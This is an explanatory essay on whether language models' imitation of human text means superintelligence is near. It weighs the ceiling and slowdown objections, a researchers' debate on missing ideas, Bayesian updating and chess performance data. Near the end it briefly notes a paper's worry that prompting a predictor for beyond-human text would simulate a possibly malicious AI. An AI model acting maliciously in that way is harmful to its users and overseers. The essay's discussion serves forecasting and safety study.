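# Does copying human intelligence into machines mean that superintelligence is near?

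## What is being copied, and what is inferred from it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gained most of their early ability by learning to predict text that people wrote. They now write software and prove theorems. Some people conclude from this that superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work, will arrive soon. Others reply that reproducing an existing ability is weak evidence about how fast AI could surpass it. A third group thinks copying human abilities matters mainly because near-human systems could do AI research and so bring about superintelligence themselves.

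The dispute turns partly on what "copying" means here, and that depends on how developers train these models.

### How a model learns from text

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a very large amount of text from web pages, books and program code, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model consists of a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate the probability of each possible next token after any stretch of text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

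Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Given the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software then compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, and does the same at every other position. A half-trained model might do this well on the last three tokens (the probabilities are invented):

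| Token that occurred | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| is | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Canberra | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The average of the last column, 0.646, is the model's log-perplexity on these tokens, which researchers also call its cross-entropy loss. In general

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token at position $i$ after seeing the ones before it. Lower is better. Perplexity proper is $e^L$, here about 1.9, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between 1.9 equally likely tokens.

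Most of the loss in the example comes from "Canberra", perhaps because the model assigned a higher probability to "Sydney". A procedure called gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. If the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.6 and the other two probabilities stay the same, the log-perplexity falls to 0.28. Pretraining repeats this adjustment over trillions of tokens. To measure progress, developers compute the log-perplexity on text that they kept out of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes it as OpenAI's main measure of progress in pretraining over the years.

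The training procedure doesn't check whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. If the writer had typed "Sydney", gradient descent would have made "Sydney" more likely. Suppose that seven in ten writers put Canberra, three put Sydney, and nothing earlier in the text distinguishes them. The model then gets its lowest average loss on that token, about 0.61, by assigning a probability of 0.7 to Canberra and 0.3 to the wrong answer, Sydney. Real text also has a minimum average loss that no model can beat. In a list of the weaknesses of loss as a measure, reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows what that minimum is.

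This is why pretraining counts as imitation learning, which trains a system to produce what a demonstrator would produce, with no separate measure of success. But the model imitates text, which leaves out much of its writers' thinking and also records things they did not control. A published proof, for example, usually omits the weeks of failed attempts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) raised this as a general problem for imitation: intuition and planning leave few traces in what people visibly do, so a learner may fail to pick them up. As for what text adds, a commenter on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a forum essay about whether language models could improve explosively, observed that predicting an experimental physics paper very accurately might take a better grasp of physics than any physicist has. That claim is about what perfect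 prediction would require, and real models are some way from it.

### Which parts of a 2026 model are imitation

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given, and it may well continue a question with more questions. To make it useful, developers fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are good answers that people write to sample requests. The model is still learning to imitate people by predicting their text, but the text now comes from people answering requests well.

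The next stage of training moves partly away from copying people. Raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater can prefer an answer she could not have written. Leike and colleagues based their proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

In trial-and-error training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The checker might be a program that runs tests on code or verifies a formal proof. Nobody has to supply an example solution, so this stage is not imitation, although the model got its starting ability from human text. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* calls this stage a reinforcement learning "gym", after which developers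 freeze the weights and release the model.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the stages after pretraining used only a small portion of the computing power until OpenAI scaled them up, which produced GPT-5. People disagree about how to describe what these stages do. Pachocki treats them as ways to bring out abilities that the model already has from pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a measure of pretraining is "missing at least half the picture". He points out that on OpenAI's own graph, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training.

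Mowshowitz's reading of the graph looks right, but it doesn't settle whether the later stages of training add abilities, because the abilities might already have been in GPT-4, unused. If the later stages only draw out what pretraining put in, a 2026 model is still essentially a copy. If they add abilities, arguments about the limits of copying apply to only part of the system.

### Human level and superintelligence

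"Human level" means performance equal to that of skilled people, but the phrase is vague unless the tasks and the people are specified. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* objects that the usual tests compare an AI system with one person, whereas science and engineering come from groups that share methods and build on the work of earlier generations. This is a fair criticism of the tests, because matching one good mathematician is much easier than matching the whole field of mathematics. The article also claims that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate, which now looks outdated. Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, cites OpenAI's report that thousands of coordinated AI agents produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems that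 each carry a million-dollar prize.

The standard definition of superintelligence, which Rafizadeh quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. Some writers call a system superintelligent when it far surpasses people in a single narrow domain, according to a report by the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus. Chess programs met that standard decades ago. Here the word always has Bostrom's broad sense.

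Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that the whole far outperforms any existing mind or institution across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly in the way that people are smarter than other animals.

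Copying bears on these forms very differently. A faithful copy of one competent engineer, with no ability that she lacks, would be well on the way to speed superintelligence, at least in engineering, if it ran a hundred times faster than she does. Ten thousand copies that shared what they learned would begin to resemble the collective form. A commenter on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argued on these grounds that AI could transform the world without being smarter than people. The essay's author agreed about the transformation but thought both routes eventually reach limits, since more copies need more resources and the speed of light restricts how fast any one copy can run. Those limits are real, but they could be far above the speed and number of human researchers.

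Quality superintelligence has no comparable shortcut, because the corpus contains no examples of it. Most of the disagreement about copying is therefore about this form. Bostrom thought that each form could in time build the other two, and if he was right, which comes first matters less than it seems.

### The argument, and three ways to object to it

Written out, the disputed inference is short:

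1. Machines have reproduced much of human intellectual ability.
2. They did so quickly.
3. So superintelligence is near.

Both premises have good support. The first has to say "much of" because, as Transformer points out, language models have absorbed shelves of books about driving and still cannot drive a car, which a teenager learns to do in about fifty hours. For the second, the economics newsletter Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel marveling that models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving, in 88 hours, a million-dollar mathematics problem.

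In *Will scaling work*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, a believer moves from premises to conclusion by arguing that crude methods and a small fraction of Microsoft's yearly revenue had already produced something like a "baby-AGI" (an early version of an AI with general, human-like ability), so nobody should be surprised if the next idea works too. Not everyone who expects superintelligence soon argues this way. Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", in a post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but he based his case on the prospect of models that automate AI research. His argument could succeed even if the believer's fails.

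The inference depends on the unstated premise that how quickly machines acquired abilities people already had is a good guide to how quickly they will acquire abilities nobody has. Critics often attack the inference by saying that the models "only copy", a phrase that covers at least three objections.

The ceiling objection is that an imitator can do no better than its source. Leike and colleagues say this holds even for a perfect imitator, and that where imitators do beat people, it is typically by being faster and more consistent. They were arguing for training models on judgements of their results instead, and their claim was about imitation alone. A critic who applies it to a whole 2026 model must also hold that the later stages of training add nothing of substance. The objection also assumes a single source with a single level of ability, but a corpus has millions of authors, and it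 isn't obvious what the ceiling is for a model that has learned from all of them.

The slowdown objection allows progress beyond human level but expects it to get much harder there. The most concrete version is in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, which supposes that the human corpus shows how people with IQs from 80 to 160 write, and that a model could extrapolate "generously" as far as 240. To go further, developers would have to pretrain a new model on at least another internet's worth of text written by those 240-level systems. The IQ figures are only illustrative, since no test measures an IQ of 240. A commenter on *Time from AGI to superintelligence is probably less than 1 year*, another forum essay, adds that some of the new material would have to come from experiments, which take time to run. These arguments assume that text remains the raw material for training. But where a checker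 can score attempts automatically, as with formal proofs, a model can generate its own training data without first needing a large body of superhuman text.

The third objection is that past progress is uninformative about what comes after human level, and it includes no forecast of its own. A physics student covers three centuries of discoveries in about four years, which shows how fast she learns what others have worked out. It would be wrong to conclude from this either that she will make the next three centuries' worth of discoveries by the end of her doctorate or that she will discover nothing.

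AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that the similarity between a genius's brain and anyone else's is only weak evidence that the step up to genius would be small for a designer. Much of the variation between people could come from harmful mutations, and it is easier to break a machine than to improve it. Two designs can therefore be very similar even though one is far harder to arrive at than the other. The paper does not estimate how large the step is.

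These objections are hard to combine. The ceiling objection implies that ability will level off, the slowdown objection implies that the curve will bend, and each needs its own evidence. Someone who thinks the record is uninformative can't cite it as evidence for either. That position fits better with the view of the machine-learning researcher Carlini (2025), who wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he would not be surprised if language models outperformed experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if they merely became cheaper and somewhat better.

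### Why a bad argument for "near" is not an argument for "far"

If one of the objections succeeds, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) finds insufficient reason to believe that superintelligence is close enough to justify taking large risks to get it. This finding is not a prediction that superintelligence is far off.

Language models might also stall while another approach succeeds. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would be lethal. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, its authors say they are unsure whether language models will get there, but they expect researchers to find other approaches if they don't. Several prominent critics of language models are already building alternatives. Yann LeCun, who said before leaving Meta that scaling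 such models would not reach even human level, now runs a company that works on one.

In the forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), the writer doubts that the present kind of model can become transformative by itself, but gives a 50 per cent chance that such models will find a better design by 2030 and expects transformative AI in two to ten years. These views are consistent, though they are one person's guesses and weak evidence about dates. Leike and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2018. They argued that imitation alone was unlikely to compete in the long run, but suggested that imitators might still serve as research assistants.

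## The case that copying human ability says little about superintelligence

Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems that would become much better than people at many kinds of work. They held in 2018 that even a perfect imitator can do no better than its source, because a person has to know which actions lead to success in order to demonstrate a task well. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, turned a game in its favour with a move, number 37, that no human would have recommended. Someone who doesn't know that Move 37 is good can't demonstrate it, and a program that only predicted the moves of strong players would have given it a low probability. A program that learns only who won has to work out for itself which moves mattered, and it may find some that people missed.

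The same paper describes how developers could go beyond imitation by first training a model to copy the steps of an expert's reasoning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, for example, the expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each of them eats in a year, and how long a pineapple keeps. Once a model can copy these steps, its developers can run many copies at once, train a second model to give the answer directly, or look for contradictions in the reasoning and remove them. None of these methods needs a better expert. A limit on an imitator therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a system built from imitators, and researchers have since found cases in which an imitator beats its sources even without these additions. Sceptics about superintelligence need more than the argument that an imitator can't surpass the experts it copies.

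### The cost of going past the human corpus

The slowdown objection starts from the premise that a language model predicts an author's next word by, in effect, simulating the author. A very large model might simulate an ordinary person better than any novelist or actor can, but it would then produce the text of an ordinary person. It could also learn to write in a single pass what takes a group of people weeks of drafting and argument, such as a good encyclopedia article, because the training corpus contains the finished articles. That skill would be superhuman and useful. But nobody ten times as capable as a person has contributed to the corpus, so pretraining gives the model no reason to simulate such a mind, however large the model is.

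Developers can try to make the model extrapolate. Some differences between an able person and an abler one are easy to guess, such as working faster, making fewer mistakes and knowing more words. It is much harder to guess how the abler person would solve a problem that nobody else could solve. It is harder still to guess what she would know if she had grown up among equals and learned from several generations of them, which is how human experts get most of what they know.

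When extrapolation runs out, the simulated experts have to write a new corpus themselves. Suppose that the next generation should be $k$ times as capable, and that this takes a model $k$ times as large. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical rule that a model's training data should grow in step with its size, it also takes $k$ times as much text. Each token of that text comes from a model that costs $k$ times as much to run, so the cost of writing the corpus grows by $k^2$. If computing capacity grows by a factor $c$ in the meantime, each generation takes $k^2/c$ times as long as the one before. With $k = 2$ and one year for the first generation, the results are:

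| Growth in computing capacity per generation | Time per generation | Years for three generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | doubles | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| 4 times | stays the same | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 8 times | halves | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 |

The objection rests on the assumption that capacity grows only in proportion to $k$, as in the top row, which its author admitted choosing because it gives an interesting result. The author actually expected capacity to grow much faster at first and to slow down only as hardware approaches physical limits. The calculation is therefore compatible with a fast climb well past human level before any slowdown. The author also made an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding, where automatic checking is quick, but doubted that it would extend to the sciences, where checking a result takes much longer.

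A simpler version of the argument doesn't need the scaling law. People can teach a machine what they know, and that might be enough to reach human level. Superintelligence would require learning things that nobody knows, so nobody can teach them. The machine has to explore strategies absent from the human examples, and it needs feedback from the world about whether they worked, because people may not recognise a good new strategy. *Alignment is a Tightrope Walk* (2025) quotes the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote that an agent without such grounding becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". DeepMind's later program AlphaZero could explore by trying any legal move, and it got feedback from the rules of the game, which determined who had won.

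I think the weak step is assuming that if nobody knows something, nobody can infer it from what people have already written.

Nobody has compared all the published measurements and papers, and a different mind might draw conclusions from them that people have missed. Good simulators could also replace some experiments. But simulators depend on assumptions, and for many systems the fastest way to learn what happens is to observe it. The argument from feedback is therefore stronger for biology than for mathematics.

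In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) extends the point to AI research. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but denies that superintelligence across all domains would follow soon after AI research is fully automated. He says models also need to be deployed and collect data in the real world, for the same reason that a body needs pain and a company needs profit.

### Missing ideas

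Someone could grant a model all the data it wants and still think that present methods lack something. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025 with a fellow researcher, Abram, takes this view. His argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. Computers don't contain those ideas by default, any more than a pile of steel happens to be a bridge.
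3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
4. So people should be quite uncertain about when the ideas will arrive.
5. Someone that uncertain should spread the probability over many years, which makes a late date likelier than confident forecasters think.

These ideas are about how a mind learns and thinks. Evolution found them by testing whole organisms, so a change to the brain that helped only after twenty years could still spread. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs. Tsvi therefore expects researchers to find the ideas that show benefits quickly and to miss many of the others.

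Tsvi also separates ideas a mind copied from ideas it reached by itself. He says a child forms the concept of a chair largely on her own and then attaches the word to it. Other people already have the concept, but she didn't copy it from them. Language models get most of their concepts from people. A few mathematicians, such as Pólya and Hadamard, wrote about the thinking that published proofs leave out, but Tsvi regards them as exceptions.

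Both men thought the models of the time did badly on unfamiliar problems. Abram found a model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. He expected larger models and better training to narrow the gap. They have done so in mathematics, if OpenAI's report of a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem is right. That somewhat weakens step 3, though proving a theorem is different from inventing the concepts a field needs.

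Tsvi also inferred from step 2 that general intelligence is probably a long way off. Abram accepted the step but not the inference, because the same reasoning would have put bridges far in the future. He added that a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. Tsvi agreed that this makes a bridge more likely to appear soon, but said that one can't predict it will take only a few years without knowing what the first bridge requires or having seen its main elements work. This seems a fair reply to a confident forecast, but it doesn't establish that general intelligence is decades away.

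His view is also compatible with steady progress. If the number of horses pulling a carriage had doubled from one to two to four to eight, it would still be a mistake to predict that a horse-drawn carriage could one day pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other technologies.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) also separates engineering from ideas, but he expects much more from the engineering. Leading researchers in the industry had told him that AI would be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He doubted it, and he thinks they believe it because they are watching models improve very fast at engineering. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, but he doesn't think this will make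 the models "dramatically different in nature".

Engineering suits automation because its results are easy to measure. An AI agent can try to increase the number of tokens a chip processes per second, or reduce the cost of an answer, without a person judging each attempt. Companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by roughly 10 to 30 per cent after announcing its price, and Lambert expects agents to make running models nearly as efficient as the chips allow. He also thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models. In biology and chemistry, he expects models to find many connections between small fields whose specialists rarely meet, but he is unsure whether that would start a new era of discovery or only speed up the current one.

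Lambert's position is in tension with his claims that coding agents make research easier and that good ideas may become much more valuable than good execution. If ideas become easy to test, researchers will test many more of them, including ideas for a different kind of model. His conclusion depends on good ideas staying scarce even when they are easy to test.

Tsvi thinks the required ideas would stay scarce. He believes most researchers never have one, and that ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. He doubts that AI assistance would do much more than double the speed of the research that matters. Abram replied that fields differ. Someone trying to speed up a typical algorithm can often make it ten or a hundred times faster by combining small improvements, and AI research might be more like that. Neither had direct evidence about which kind of field AI research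 is.

### How much the success of imitation should change a forecast

The sceptics also have a point about the past, which doesn't depend on the predicted obstacles above. The human corpus would exist whether superintelligence was five years away or fifty. If a large neural network could learn to imitate it in either case, the fact that one did is weak evidence about how far away superintelligence is.

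Tsvi calls the mistake here a "missing update", a term from his earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. People saw language models do impressive things and concluded, rightly, that the models were surprisingly general. They should also have concluded that doing those things takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Abram agreed with something like this. He had expected a machine that could converse so well to understand much more than language models turned out to.

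Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the change should be. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that, before language models, someone gave a 20 per cent probability to "near", meaning that superintelligence would arrive within some fixed period, and 80 per cent to "far". She thought that imitation had a 0.9 chance of succeeding if superintelligence was near and a 0.6 chance if it was far. Then imitation succeeds, and her new probability is

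$$P(\text{near}\mid\text{success})=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6}=\frac{0.18}{0.66}\approx 0.27$$

She should move from 20 per cent to about 27. What matters is the ratio of the two chances, 0.9 to 0.6, which makes the success only one and a half times as likely if superintelligence is near. If the chances are further apart, the same success counts for much more:

| Chance of success if near | Chance of success if far | Probability of "near" after the success |
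| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |

A person who believed that only a mind close to superintelligence could hold a conversation or write a program belongs in the bottom row, and had good reason to be alarmed by ChatGPT. The missing update is a reason to move up the table. But choosing the row after seeing the result is risky, because almost any success looks easy in hindsight. A sceptic who always says "that didn't need much intelligence after all" will never learn from a success. Abram had this worry about the word "creative", which people can keep redefining as whatever AI cannot yet do.

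The opposite error is to count the same evidence many times. Suppose a model passes ten professional examinations, and the person in the example treats each pass as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her probability would climb from 20 per cent to over 93. But the model may have passed all ten because its training corpus covers the material. After the first few passes, the rest are almost equally likely whether superintelligence is near or far off, so they should barely change her probability. Tsvi similarly says that steady growth in what models can do with human knowledge isn't mounting evidence that they can manage without it, though he isn't sure of his reasoning there.

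Better evidence would be something that is much likelier if superintelligence is near. Tsvi named three things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as the ones people invent;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the models of 2025 with 300 times less training data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times).

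Each of these would be hard to explain as copying finished human work, and the last concerns the well-known fact that people learn from far less text than models do. Suppose that a system has a 0.5 chance of doing insightful science on its own by some date if superintelligence is near, and a 0.05 chance if it is far. The person who puts the chance that superintelligence is near at 27 per cent should raise it to about 79 per cent if a system does such science by then, and lower it to about 16 per cent if none does. The reported Navier–Stokes proof doesn't clearly meet the first test, which is about concepts rather than proofs, but it comes much closer than passing another exam would.

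The same reasoning applies to trends. Abram had begun the debate by saying that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi answered that the training data come from people, which would explain a stop there, and Abram accepted that this defeated the argument as he had first put it. He then compared the growth of AI to water behind a dam that had risen from an inch to several feet, and worried that it would soon flow over the top. Tsvi agreed that this was alarming, but said that the water had risen so fast because somebody had just fully opened a second dam upstream. He meant that models had improved so fast because developers had given them a store of existing human knowledge, which could happen only once.

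This is a good reason not to extend the line on the graph without asking what drove it. It leaves open how much of the rise came from human data and whether that supply is nearly exhausted. Abram thought much of the water was still on its way. He also thought it might burst another dam, because a model that merely gathered and applied every existing idea in AI could speed up research a great deal. Tsvi conceded that there were other dams and that he didn't know how many would have to open.

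### Where a forecast of delay has to come from

In the example, the person ended at 27 per cent, higher than where she started. Someone who had started at 60 per cent would have ended at about 69. Showing that evidence is weak can only move people back towards what they believed before they saw it. A sceptic who wants to say that superintelligence is probably decades away must also argue that the remaining problems are hard and will take a long time to solve.

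Leike and colleagues don't offer such a premise. They were looking for a training method that could reach superhuman performance, and they thought they had a promising candidate. The slowdown objection does include one, that each new corpus costs more than the last. So does the argument from exploration, if feedback from the world is slow to collect. Reed adds that deployment is also needed. Lambert's premise is that faster engineering won't change what kind of thing a model is.

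Tsvi supplies the strongest premise, that several deep ideas are missing. He put the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2030 at under 4 per cent. By that term he means a system that could affect the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by working out how to work things out. His estimate is low because he thinks those ideas are missing. A reader who accepts everything he says about imitation but thinks the remaining ideas are few or easy could reasonably give a much higher estimate. Abram, who accepted much of what Tsvi says about imitation, lowered his own probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent.

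Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* questions the popular assumption that automating AI research is enough to get from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion within a year. Present methods might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that a shortage of data would slow things down, but replies that the methods could change. AI systems could first become superintelligent at AI research, which they can do inside a data centre, and then design an algorithm that learns a job from as few examples as a person needs. Collecting those examples might take a few months.

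The reply works only if AI systems can get that good at AI research without the missing data or the missing ideas. Tsvi would deny that they can, and Lambert expects AI to automate research on the present class of models, which may be a long way from finding a new way of learning. People learn from far fewer examples than language models do, so a better algorithm is possible. It is much harder to say how long finding one would take, and the fact that imitation is weak evidence doesn't suggest a longer or shorter time.

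## The case that progress does not stop at human level

People who expect machines to go well past human level can argue from the task on which language models train, from how much better than the best people it is possible to be, or from what a developer could do with a machine only as good as a skilled person. None of these arguments depends on how fast machines caught up with people.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

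In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models), Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks whether this task ever requires more intelligence than that of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

He thinks progress does not stop at human level, because predicting a particular text can take more intelligence than writing something like it. Anyone can pick two large prime numbers and have a computer multiply them. But if a web page lists the product and then the two primes, predicting the primes means factoring the product, and nobody has a practical way to do that for large enough numbers. Similarly, making a slip of the tongue takes no skill, but predicting the exact slip would require understanding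 the speaker very well. An actress with that understanding could play the speaker, slips included, without being error-prone herself.

Tables of experimental results are a more useful case. Suppose that a physics paper reports how long pendulums of different lengths take to swing forth and back:

| Length (metres) | Period (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.42 |
| 1.00 | 2.01 |
| 2.00 | 2.84 |

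The experimenter only had to time the pendulums and write down the readings. A model that has learned only what such tables look like might spread its probability evenly over the 300 values from 0.50 to 3.49 seconds. If each reading counts as one token, its loss on each is $\ln 300 \approx 5.7$. Another model might have learned that the period is $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $L$ is the pendulum's length and $g$ is the strength of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. It can narrow each reading to about five values, allowing for small timing errors, so its loss is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$.

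Physicists have known this law for centuries, so a model could learn it from a textbook. But learning the law would reduce the loss just as much if nobody had ever discovered it, because the pendulums determined the numbers, whatever the experimenter understood about them. Yudkowsky quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

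A forum post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, applies the same reasoning to chess. ("GPT-N" stands for any future model in the series.) Simulating the people who wrote a corpus may not be enough to predict it perfectly, because people are only part of what produced it. The model has no need to know the genome of the next pandemic virus, which isn't in the corpus because nobody knows it. But suppose the corpus includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. Even if a person typed in the moves, a model that could play as well as Stockfish would predict them better than one that played like the typist. A user could then get strong chess from the model by giving it the opening moves of a "Stockfish game" and playing whatever it predicts next.

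This answers the ceiling objection well. Leike and colleagues were describing a learner that copies a person's demonstrations, but a corpus also contains records of engines, experiments and markets, whose behaviour perhaps no one can predict.

### Why a model might not learn what the task demands

The main reply in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion but rejects his argument. A human brain also predicts what its senses will receive next. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything observable, including the particle collisions recorded at the Large Hadron Collider, but trying to do it doesn't mean that people have that understanding. Brains and language models both have limited resources, so what they learn depends on which predictions they can improve using few of those resources. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers,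 and we can infer very little about how clever they are from the difficulty of that task.

Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text can't produce abilities people lack. The commenter agreed that this claim is false. They therefore agreed that the task doesn't limit models to human level, but they didn't settle how capable any actual model will become.

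The pendulum table shows why the pressure to learn such things can be weak. Knowing the law lowers the loss by about 4.1 units on each reading. But if only one token in a million is such a reading (the frequencies here are invented), the average loss falls by only 0.000004. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation that lowered the loss by 0.01 on one token in ten would lower the average by 0.001, about 240 times as much. Gradient descent also works in small steps, so a skill is easier to learn if partly learning it already lowers the loss. A model that has learned only that longer pendulums swing more slowly can already predict the table better, while one that has learned half of a method for factoring large numbers may predict the primes no better than before.

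In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think a capable language model has to represent the world around an author as well as the author, because what people write depends on what is going on around them. Each further improvement in how the model represents the world improves its predictions by less, so they expect it to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events only roughly. They also worry that models use up capacity on synonyms and formatting, but they think this problem should shrink with training, because once a model has learned the easy details, more of the remaining improvement has to come from predicting harder content. This seems right, although some of the remaining prediction error is noise that no model could predict.

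A model that had learned more than the people who wrote its training text knew might still not show it. If a user gives it the first half of an ordinary essay, the best prediction of the second half is more ordinary essay. Hubinger and colleagues look at how developers could get more out of a predictor by choosing the text it continues. For example, developers could give the model a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for a record from one year later. To predict the second record well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have found.

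Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a median person would produce from the "max human" level, the best that any conceivable person or group could do. Their example is a group of highly capable people working under perfect conditions for five years. Researchers have seen smaller models outperform those they imitate. A model could likewise outperform everyone whose writing it was trained on and still be below the "max human" level, because no such group contributed to its training data.

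A text beyond the maximum human level couldn't plausibly have a human author, so a good predictor would infer that an AI wrote it and try to predict what that AI would write. The paper treats asking for such text as unsafe because that AI might be malicious. This limits what developers can safely request in this way, but not what a model can do.

The slowdown objection doesn't clearly apply to the max human level. The objection rests on the corpus containing no one ten times as capable as a person, but a model doesn't need an example of such a mind to predict what an unusually good team would do with five undisturbed years. It would still have to extrapolate from real teams, which worked under worse conditions, and the prediction argument doesn't show that it would do so accurately.

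### How wide the human range is

In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all sit near the low end. He thinks the usual scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, is parochial. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a scale much like Yudkowsky's. If this scale is accurate, a steadily improving machine will pass from dull to brilliant very quickly and then keep improving, since there is nothing special about Einstein's level that would stop it.

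The picture combines two claims. One is that there is a great deal of room above the best people. The other is that the distance from ordinary to brilliant is short, and a forecast that superintelligence is near depends much more on this one. In 2020 AI Impacts looked up how long machines had taken to cover that distance:

| Task | Around beginner level | Around the level of the best people | Years |
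| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | about 21 |
| Naming what is in a photograph | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are less exact than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting point from a graph that cites no source and puts a 1957 program at about 800 on the Elo scale, which measures strength by results against rated opponents. A rating of 800 is a beginner's. The end point is 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902, a higher rating than any person had achieved even by 2020. That is later than most people would expect, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish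 a higher rating.

Chess programs kept improving after that, and the best one was rated 3558 in July 2020. The top program's rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and by about 47 points a year over the next fourteen years. Programs and people may not be rated on quite the same scale, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that progress slowed at the top of the human range. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, and by the standard Elo formula he could expect to score about two points in a hundred games against the 2020 program.

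The same figures fit Yudkowsky's line less well, because on the Elo scale people don't crowd together at the left end. Carlsen is rated 2,082 points above a beginner at 800, and the program is 676 points above Carlsen. The human range therefore covers about three-quarters of the distance from a beginner to the best player, human or machine, that existed in 2020. However, Elo measures only who beats whom at one game, and nobody knows how much higher ratings could go.

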